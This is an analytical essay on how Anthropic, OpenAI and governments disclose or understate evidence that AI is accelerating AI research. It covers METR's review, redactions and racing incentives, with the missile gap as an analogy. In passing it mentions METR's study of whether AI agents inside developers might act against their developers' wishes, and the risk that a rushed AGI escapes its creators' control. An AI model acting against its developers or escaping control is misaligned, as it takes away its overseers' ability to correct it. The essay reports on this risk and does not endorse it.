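Even with a fixed definition, the answer depends heavily on the measure. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In an informal poll in October, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Yet Anthropic was reporting an overall research speed-up of less than two times.

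These figures can all be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress depends on more than researchers' labour. It comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if that computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling that pace takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

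Overall progress is therefore a better measure of the danger than lines of code, but it is also harder to estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's separate estimates of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks. A developer with that much freedom in choosing assumptions could arrive at a figure above or below 2 without doing anything improper.

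Anthropic uses an internal test called CoBench to judge whether AI could replace its researchers. Models must diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8 percent, up from 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent, so Model 2 was clearly below the threshold. But the company wrote the test, chose the threshold and removed the tasks that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already do reliably. Anyone who relied only on Anthropic's broad index of general capabilities would have missed most of the improvement in research ability, because Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on that index, or about a month of progress.

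Test results also depend on how much effort a developer puts into testing. More effort can reveal more ability, but a developer hoping for a low result has little reason to try harder. In October 2024 Anthropic itself disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a weak staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative, presumably by mistake, which matters in a survey that small. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it if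 it had seen only the report.

### From "not yet" to "met"

The clearest case of a developer reporting on itself near a threshold ran from August to November 2026. Anthropic published a new risk report on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company saw signs that AI was accelerating research, and that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low." Anthropic also reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

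METR, which had begun a deeper investigation at Anthropic two days earlier, read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

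The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. Suppose the estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that the true speed-up exceeded 2 would be about 46 percent. Lowering the estimate to 1.8, to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that it was too high, still leaves a chance of about 25 percent. Readers could not infer odds like these from "not yet." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

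The next public figure was vaguer still. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in late September, in the system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 5.5. The calculation may have used different data from August's, but "1.5 times or more" could also describe a speed-up of 1.97 times, and a reader would naturally imagine something lower. Some well-informed outsiders had much lower figures in mind. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz mostly blames the listeners, since people inside the companies had been warning loudly that progress was speeding up.

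Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, followed on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it on 2 November. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) identified a new passage in the filing's risk factors warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

METR published its review of the August report three days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

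On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again and said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

The basis matters because since April, Anthropic's policy had covered doublings that the company "observes or expects". If Anthropic already expected in August that its speed-up would soon pass 2, it could have declared the threshold met then. Nobody outside the company knows what it expected. New models and three more months of data may have changed its expectations, or it may have given those expectations more weight in November than in August.

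Anthropic's incentives had also changed. In August it was writing a voluntary report for readers interested in safety, but by November it was writing a prospectus, where leaving out an important fact can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review before publication, so it almost certainly knew METR was about to say that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Investors may even have welcomed the news, because the speed-up that triggers duties under the safety policy is also a selling point in a prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI.

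### How much of this was understatement

Anthropic was genuinely uncertain. Its best estimate was below 2, it suspected the true figure was lower, and its staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. An honest company could have answered "not yet" if asked for a yes or no. Even METR, which had access to the private evidence, could not rule out a figure well below 2.

The threshold is also only an early warning. Anthropic worries most about a process in which AI multiplies the effective scale of training by a thousand to ten billion times within a year. A speed-up of 2.03 times instead of 1.97 would hardly change the risk of that. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic hid a danger and not just a borderline result.

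The best evidence of Anthropic's good faith is that it gave METR the private report, internal data and interviews with staff, and let METR publish its disagreement. Anthropic's policy did not require it to show the report to an outsider, because it had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. A company set on hiding its position would be unlikely to do this. Anthropic was also publicising the acceleration in general terms, in *When AI builds itself* and in Amodei's September call for a slowdown. But those statements carried less risk than giving the missing estimate would have, because neither put Anthropic above a threshold.

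The omission is still hard to explain away. Anthropic usually withholds detail to protect commercial secrets, but a rival would have learned hardly anything more from "roughly two" than from "not yet two." The company acknowledged in the private version that it might be over the line, but told the public flatly that it wasn't. This was a mild understatement, and the threshold gives developers a reason to understate. The company may have wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing the line, or an editor may have wanted a simple sentence.

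Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. The policy requires outside review if that report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the same threshold. The company based its November declaration on future models, so it could still argue that none of its existing models has crossed it.

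## Why developers keep evidence from rivals

Anthropic would hardly have helped its competitors by writing "roughly two" in its August report. Training records, research methods, failed experiments and the strongest models would help a rival more, and these make up most of what frontier developers withhold. A developer has a commercial reason to keep them private even when no regulator or investor would react to them, and this keeps them from the public too.

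### What rivals could do with the evidence

Frontier developers now get much of their progress from better methods, which are easier to copy than a data centre. In early December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer operations. A rival that learns of a better algorithm can run it on the chips it already has, whereas it would have to buy more chips to copy a model that depended on enormous computing power.

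Failed experiments are valuable for the same reason. If a company has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and enough computing power to test one a month, it will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. A rival that sees only the nine failures can go straight to the idea that works. A bare progress figure helps less, but a company whose training has stalled can still learn from it that others have found a way forward.

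News of a breakthrough also affects how much rivals spend. In a simple contest model that goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, two companies compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both value the prize at $200 billion (an invented figure), each spends $50 billion, because at that point spending another dollar adds a dollar of expected winnings.

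Now suppose one company discovers that AI speeds up research so much that the prize is really worth $400 billion. If it keeps quiet, its rival still spends $50 billion. The company then does best by spending about $91 billion, which gives it a 65 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of about $167 billion. If the rival learns of the discovery, both spend $100 billion. The company's chance of winning falls to 50 percent and its expected profit to $100 billion, so keeping the secret is worth about $67 billion to the company.

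The model leaves out rivals who give up because they think they are too far behind, and a company might boast to discourage them. It also assumes that the rival doesn't notice the extra $41 billion of spending, which would be hard to hide if the money were spent on chips.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can sell a new model while using it for its own research, so selling it doesn't slow that research much, although customers do tie up chips. But rivals can buy access too, and the more the model speeds up research, the more the company has to lose by releasing it. Suppose three months of private use would put the company three months further ahead, but rivals with access would win back two of those months. Customers would pay $3 billion in that time. If each month of lead is worth $1 billion, the company should sell. If each is worth $2 billion, it should wait, because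 the two lost months would cost it more than customers would pay.

Anthropic's latest figures show how far private models can be ahead of public ones. 机器之心 reports that the company had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic confirmed that the November model was the strongest in use inside the company.

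This doesn't show that Anthropic was hoarding it, because the model dated only from November and testing a new model takes time. The August model scored 175.8, so customers had little reason to want it once Fable 5.2 was out.

When a company releases a model, outsiders run their own benchmarks, look for flaws and compare it with its competitors, whether or not the company likes the results. If the company only uses the model internally, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as orders for chips, or on results like the Navier–Stokes proof, which the company can publish whenever it likes.

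Many legal duties also begin only at release. California's SB 53 requires a report on each new model only when the developer makes the model available to third parties. The state receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public can't read them. In the European Union, most of the AI Act's duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. The Act's preamble indicates that they should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model used only for AI research qualifies. However, a developer may have to notify the European Commission before release, once it learns that a model will pass the computation threshold.

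McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some models may not be subject to duties even after release. Most of Anthropic's newest models apparently fell short of the 10^26 operations that trigger SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although the comparison isn't exact because the laws also count later fine-tuning. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, and since June it has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. But outsiders could only guess at the computation until the company chose to reveal it, and it was natural to assume that the largest developers' newest models all passed the 10^26 threshold.

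### What METR found at Anthropic

METR got a rare look at a developer's private evidence from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

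METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and the public evidence for it comes mainly from the capabilities index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
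| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 times means Anthropic fitted nearly two years of earlier progress into one. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's best models were also close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes differences between them harder to measure.

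METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life."

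### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and to avoid speeding up other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

A rival could plausibly use all of these. It could use estimates of algorithmic progress to see how much improvement it was missing, and details of bottlenecks to decide where to spend money. Readers would also need this information to judge whether the acceleration will continue. According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

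METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Readers who don't want to rely on it have only the index, which is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions, so readers have to trust that this risk didn't soften its account.

The secrecy probably made Anthropic's progress look less certain than METR thought it was. Cotra considers the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, because a simple extrapolation from it leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Readers who doubt that extrapolation can't check the evidence that would help settle whether it holds.

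### How outsiders underestimated the speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of at most 1.3 times during 2026 was not unusual. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated how likely progress was to triple in speed if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert put the chance at 20.5 percent and the median superforecaster at 18 percent. A doubling doesn't prove them wrong about a tripling, but their answers show that informed people thought a very large speed-up was unlikely.

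Public models gave them little reason to change their minds. On the research group Epoch AI's own version of the index, which covers public models, the best score rose from 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 12 points a year. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6, or about 15 points a year. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the apparent speedup could easily have been noise.

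Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could likewise have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That argument no longer held once the internal models were included. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9 times.

Anthropic had published some evidence of acceleration, but without enough explanation to persuade people. It reported that staff felt four times as productive with Mythos, a surprising figure that was easy to dismiss because the company had something to sell and kept its reasons private. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* then asked the company to explain why it believed the figure, even if it had to redact part of the answer, and suggested that a third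 party carry out such surveys.

Forecasters can also be too cautious when the evidence is public. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The earlier measurements were public, but she had mostly extended a trend that was about to get steeper. Better access to companies would not have prevented all such mistakes.

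### OpenAI publishes its training record

By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November, 17 days after METR's report. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but thought shared safety standards were urgent enough to justify this. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to exceed them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

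The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. At the recent pace, the unreleased model was about ten weeks ahead.

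Outsiders could now see an acceleration at OpenAI, but not its cause. An anonymous forum contributor, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that it might have little to do with AI speeding up research. People in the industry widely believed that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. If it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research could have improved its models all at once. gw didn't claim to know that this had happened, but thought that anyone with a more dramatic explanation should rule it out first. The published figures can't rule it out, because they show only how much the models improved, not how OpenAI improved them.

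OpenAI could publish the figures with little risk because competitors learned from them that large gains in pretraining were possible, but not how to get them. The figures also made OpenAI look strong, so generosity was probably not the only motive. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the test uses private code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement.

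Loss also doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, so a reader who saw only the loss curve would have missed the improvement.

Anthropic followed on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that he was "responding in kind" and released a loss curve and index scores, including those of the three unreleased models. OpenAI's publication of its record had made Anthropic's silence awkward. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to do the same, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had thanked OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did."

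Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspected that Anthropic's loss scores were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's report, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too sensitive in early November. It may have had a good reason to change its mind, since a secret is less valuable once a competitor has revealed similar information. But the curve Anthropic published goes back to the first Claude model, from March 2023, and a score that old can hardly have been much use to anyone building a model in 2026.

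### What limits the secrecy

Information about training gets out in other ways. gw's explanation of OpenAI's jump relied on industry reporting and Greg Brockman's public remarks about two years of research coming to fruition. Staff also move between companies. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and although trade-secret law bars them from taking documents or passing on confidential methods, they still remember which ideas failed. Companies try to control what staff tell outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, though the researchers dispute that account.

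Secrecy may work least well against the rivals it is meant for, because researchers who change jobs take their knowledge to other developers. If competitors learn of a method within months anyway, continued secrecy mainly keeps it from regulators and voters.

Developers also need money, which limits how long they can keep a good model to themselves. A company that stopped releasing models would lose its customers to competitors that kept releasing them, and Anthropic has released three versions of Fable since June. This competition probably keeps the gap between private and public models to a few months. But a gap of that length matters more now, because if progress has doubled in speed, each month of delay hides about as much progress as two months did before.

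Investors also want evidence, and a developer can often satisfy them by sharing its results but not its methods. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had solved Navier–Stokes, which showed how capable the model was without revealing to rivals how to build it. A developer that had discovered something alarming about such a model would have much less reason to disclose it.

### Trade secrets and concealed risks

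A trade secret is know-how that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Concealing a risk means withholding information people need to judge or reduce a danger to themselves. A developer that withholds evidence about research acceleration may be doing both, protecting a trade secret and concealing a risk, because the evidence might help a rival build a stronger model and also help the public decide whether anyone should build one.

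Anthropic may have made the redactions for safety reasons. If the evidence would speed up every developer, publishing it would leave less time to make the models safe. A company that cared only about its market share would redact the same passages, so readers can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. OpenAI weighed a similar risk and decided to publish its loss curve, though the curve was probably less revealing than what METR saw.

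Anthropic let METR publish its findings about risk, including the unwelcome one that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's threshold. It removed the supporting detail, as one would expect from a company protecting know-how. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) fits this reading. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. They seem to have been more willing to share evidence of possible misbehaviour, which embarrasses a company, than evidence about research, which helps its rivals.

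A company with a legitimate secret can also show the evidence in confidence to a regulator or an independent evaluator, who can tell the public whether the company's conclusion holds up. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it makes them publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the secret allows, and keep the full version for five years. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the unredacted report without giving it to OpenAI. If a company refused even confidential review, it could no longer justify withholding the evidence by the need to keep it from rivals.

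One of Anthropic's decisions is harder to defend on competitive grounds. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion. A competitor might learn something about Anthropic's priorities from the division, but very little about how to build a better model. The public would have learned whether the company's spending matched its warnings.

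## Why governments talk progress up and play it down

Anthropic redacts reports with rival companies in mind, but a government's rivals are other states. Political scientists have long studied when one state gains by misleading another. A state can gain by looking stronger or weaker than it is. It must also consider voters, investors and its own agencies.

### Bluffing and feigning weakness

War destroys lives and property, so two states that agreed on each side's chances of winning could divide what they were disputing to match those odds, and both would be better off than if they fought. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to do this. One of his answers was that each state knows more about its own strength than its opponent does and has a reason to lie about it.

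Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. The first country is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. War is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to a strong country and 40 − 10 = 30 to a weak one, so a strong country would settle for 60 and a weak one for 30. The second country doesn't know which it faces. If it offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when the first country is weak, but when the first country is strong, they fight and the second country gets 30 − 10 = 20 on average. The low offer is better on average unless the first country is at least 60 percent likely to be strong.

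A weak country therefore gains 30 by persuading its opponent that it is strong. A strong country has trouble proving its strength, because a weak one would make the same claims, so it and its opponent may fight a war that neither wanted. Fearon argued that words alone rarely solve this. The strong country has to do something that a weak one would find too costly or risky, such as mobilising its army.

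Branislav Slantchev pointed out in *Feigning Weakness* (2010) that a strong country may prefer to hide its strength. An opponent that expects a weak enemy prepares less, which might raise the strong country's chance of winning from 70 to 90 percent. The strong country could then gain more by fighting than by proving its strength. Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War. In October 1950, Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu river by night and hiding from American aircraft by day. Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, had just told President Truman that China could get no more than 60,000 men across. By late November about 300,000 had crossed, and they drove MacArthur's forces out of North Korea.

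In AI, a rival prepares by speeding up its own programme. How much a government's statements can affect this depends on what each side gains by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so nothing it hears about its rival should change its decision.

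Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because a rushed AGI could escape the winner's control. Suppose that this danger cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country that expects its rival to hold back should now hold back too, because holding back together is worth 3, but a country that expects its rival to race should race. With these numbers, racing becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival is racing passes 20 percent. An official who wants money for a race then only has to show that the chance China is racing is above 20 percent. A government that wants its rival to stay calm has to keep the rival's estimate of that chance low, and may talk about hospitals and factories instead of AGI.

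### Motives at home

A government can also gain from optimism among its own citizens. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump announced the Stargate data centre project from the White House, which let him share the credit for a private investment. Agencies that expect a technology to matter soon can ask for bigger budgets to deal with it.

Politicians also use the race with China to argue against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. He thinks this belief lasts because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. That argument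 was not enough in the Senate, which removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

Officials also have reasons to play progress down. A minister who announces that AI may soon replace half of all office workers, or escape human control, will immediately be asked what the government plans to do. An adequate response may require a new law, a new agency or much more welfare spending. If the stock market depends on AI companies, an alarming speech could also wipe out savings, and the minister would be blamed even if the warning was right.

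Governments sometimes say they are withholding information to avoid panic. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because sociologists have studied disasters since the 1950s and found that people who learn of a danger seldom panic. Fear of panic can still influence what officials say, even if the public would not panic.

### The missile gap

American fears about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 show how these motives can combine. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik on the same type of rocket. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then began to exaggerate. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled asking him how he could say such things when the country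 had only a handful, and Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

Many of them did. The table compares American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force with what satellites later found.

| Source of the figure | Date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence estimate | August 1958 | Perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force view in a later estimate | August 1960 | About 200 by mid-1961 |
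| CIA view in the same estimate | August 1960 | About 150 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy view in the same estimate | August 1960 | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| Estimate based on satellite photographs | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Force actually deployed | Late 1961 | About 4 |

The United States had several dozen ICBMs of its own by then, so there was a gap, but in America's favour.

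The estimates of August 1960 matched each service's budget interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. All three had the same photographs and lacked evidence about most of the country. But budget interests don't explain all of the error, since even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories *could* build if the leadership gave them priority, and readers took it as a forecast of what they would build. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and took many hours to prepare for launch, and the analysts hadn't foreseen that the Soviet Union would deploy hardly any and wait for a better one.

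Politicians gained as well. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap in the Senate and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. When his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, the White House quickly denied that the government had reached that conclusion. Kennedy's staff said they were waiting for a proper review, which may have been true, but Kennedy was also about to ask Congress for more missiles.

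President Eisenhower had suspected for years that the missile gap was imaginary. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no deployed ICBMs. He couldn't settle the argument, partly because he wanted to keep the flights secret and partly because the planes had covered only some of the places where missiles might be. A company has the same difficulty when it wants to prove that it has no stronger model in its laboratory.

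Khrushchev's bluff worked for about four years. It gave weight to his threats over Berlin and cost far less than building the missiles. But it also provoked the United States into a build-up that he couldn't yet match, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that, even after a Soviet first strike, American forces could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could by striking first. Many historians see Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year as an attempt to catch up cheaply.

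Satellites ended the argument because they could photograph the launch sites that missiles need. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not how good the models inside are. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed less computation than outsiders assumed, which suggests that even the size of the building is a poor guide. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could each believe they were ahead and enter a crisis expecting to win.

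### How Washington talks AI up

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told reporters that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. The commission had only weak evidence that the Chinese state was pursuing AGI in particular, and much of it was also consistent with China simply wanting a strong AI industry.

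The incoming Trump administration used the proposal's language without adopting the proposal itself. It called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme at the Department of Energy to train AI on the government's scientific data and use it to speed up research. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", and the department set a goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. This is an ambitious claim about what AI will do for science, but the programme doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon.

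Trump has been more emphatic in person. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in September 2026, adding that the United States was leading "by a lot" (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)). The size of the lead depends on the measure, and a president who doesn't name one can point to whichever is most flattering. Abiri cites a comparison in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The comparison, from early 2025, relies on Chatbot Arena, a ranking that Meta and others had learned to game. The American lead in advanced chips was much larger.

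On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people think super intelligence "is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". This comparison is close to the definition of transformative AI, and few heads of government have described AI in such strong terms.

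Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, although superintelligence in the researchers' sense doesn't exist yet. He probably isn't making a claim about progress, though taken literally, the term overstates it more than anything Jensen Huang or Greg Brockman said that autumn. He had complained at an AI event in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial" and wanted a new name. The rebranding still causes confusion, because a reader who sees that America "leads the world in super intelligence" can't tell whether an official means chatbots or the superintelligence that researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton worry about.

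### How Washington plays it down

In the summer of 2025, White House advisers told the public that AGI was not close. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, disappointing many people who had expected a leap. Two days later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that their proponents had predicted one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models were converging in ability. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

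One disappointing product couldn't prove that. Three weeks earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which was public evidence that the companies had better models in reserve. The advisers also had a policy to defend. Within days, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Such sales are hard to justify if the chips could soon give China a decisive weapon, but much easier to justify if AI is an ordinary industry in which America wants customers. Sacks and Krishnan had described winning the race largely as winning market share.

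But they may well have meant what they wrote. Many independent observers drew the same conclusion from GPT-5, and part of Sacks's argument has held up, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still close together more than a year later. But he was wrong to infer that progress was slow, because all of the leading companies sped up.

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development. ABC News reports that Trump told journalists he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI, and that there would be "more good than bad" from it. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

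Trump's denial is half right. He played down the danger of AI, or at least the need to do anything about it, but he didn't say that AI was advancing slowly. He had a reason to say the opposite, because a stalled technology isn't worth racing for. He had opposed most AI regulation since he returned to office, so the midterm elections, then seven weeks away, can't be the main reason for his position, even though data centres had become unpopular with voters.

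Vice President Vance sounded more troubled, saying the administration was "concerned", but he added that companies begging the government to regulate them felt "a bit like a Trojan horse". In other words, he discounted the warnings because he suspected the companies of an ulterior motive. Anyone who discounts warnings too heavily will miss a true one, and Vance didn't say what evidence would have persuaded him.

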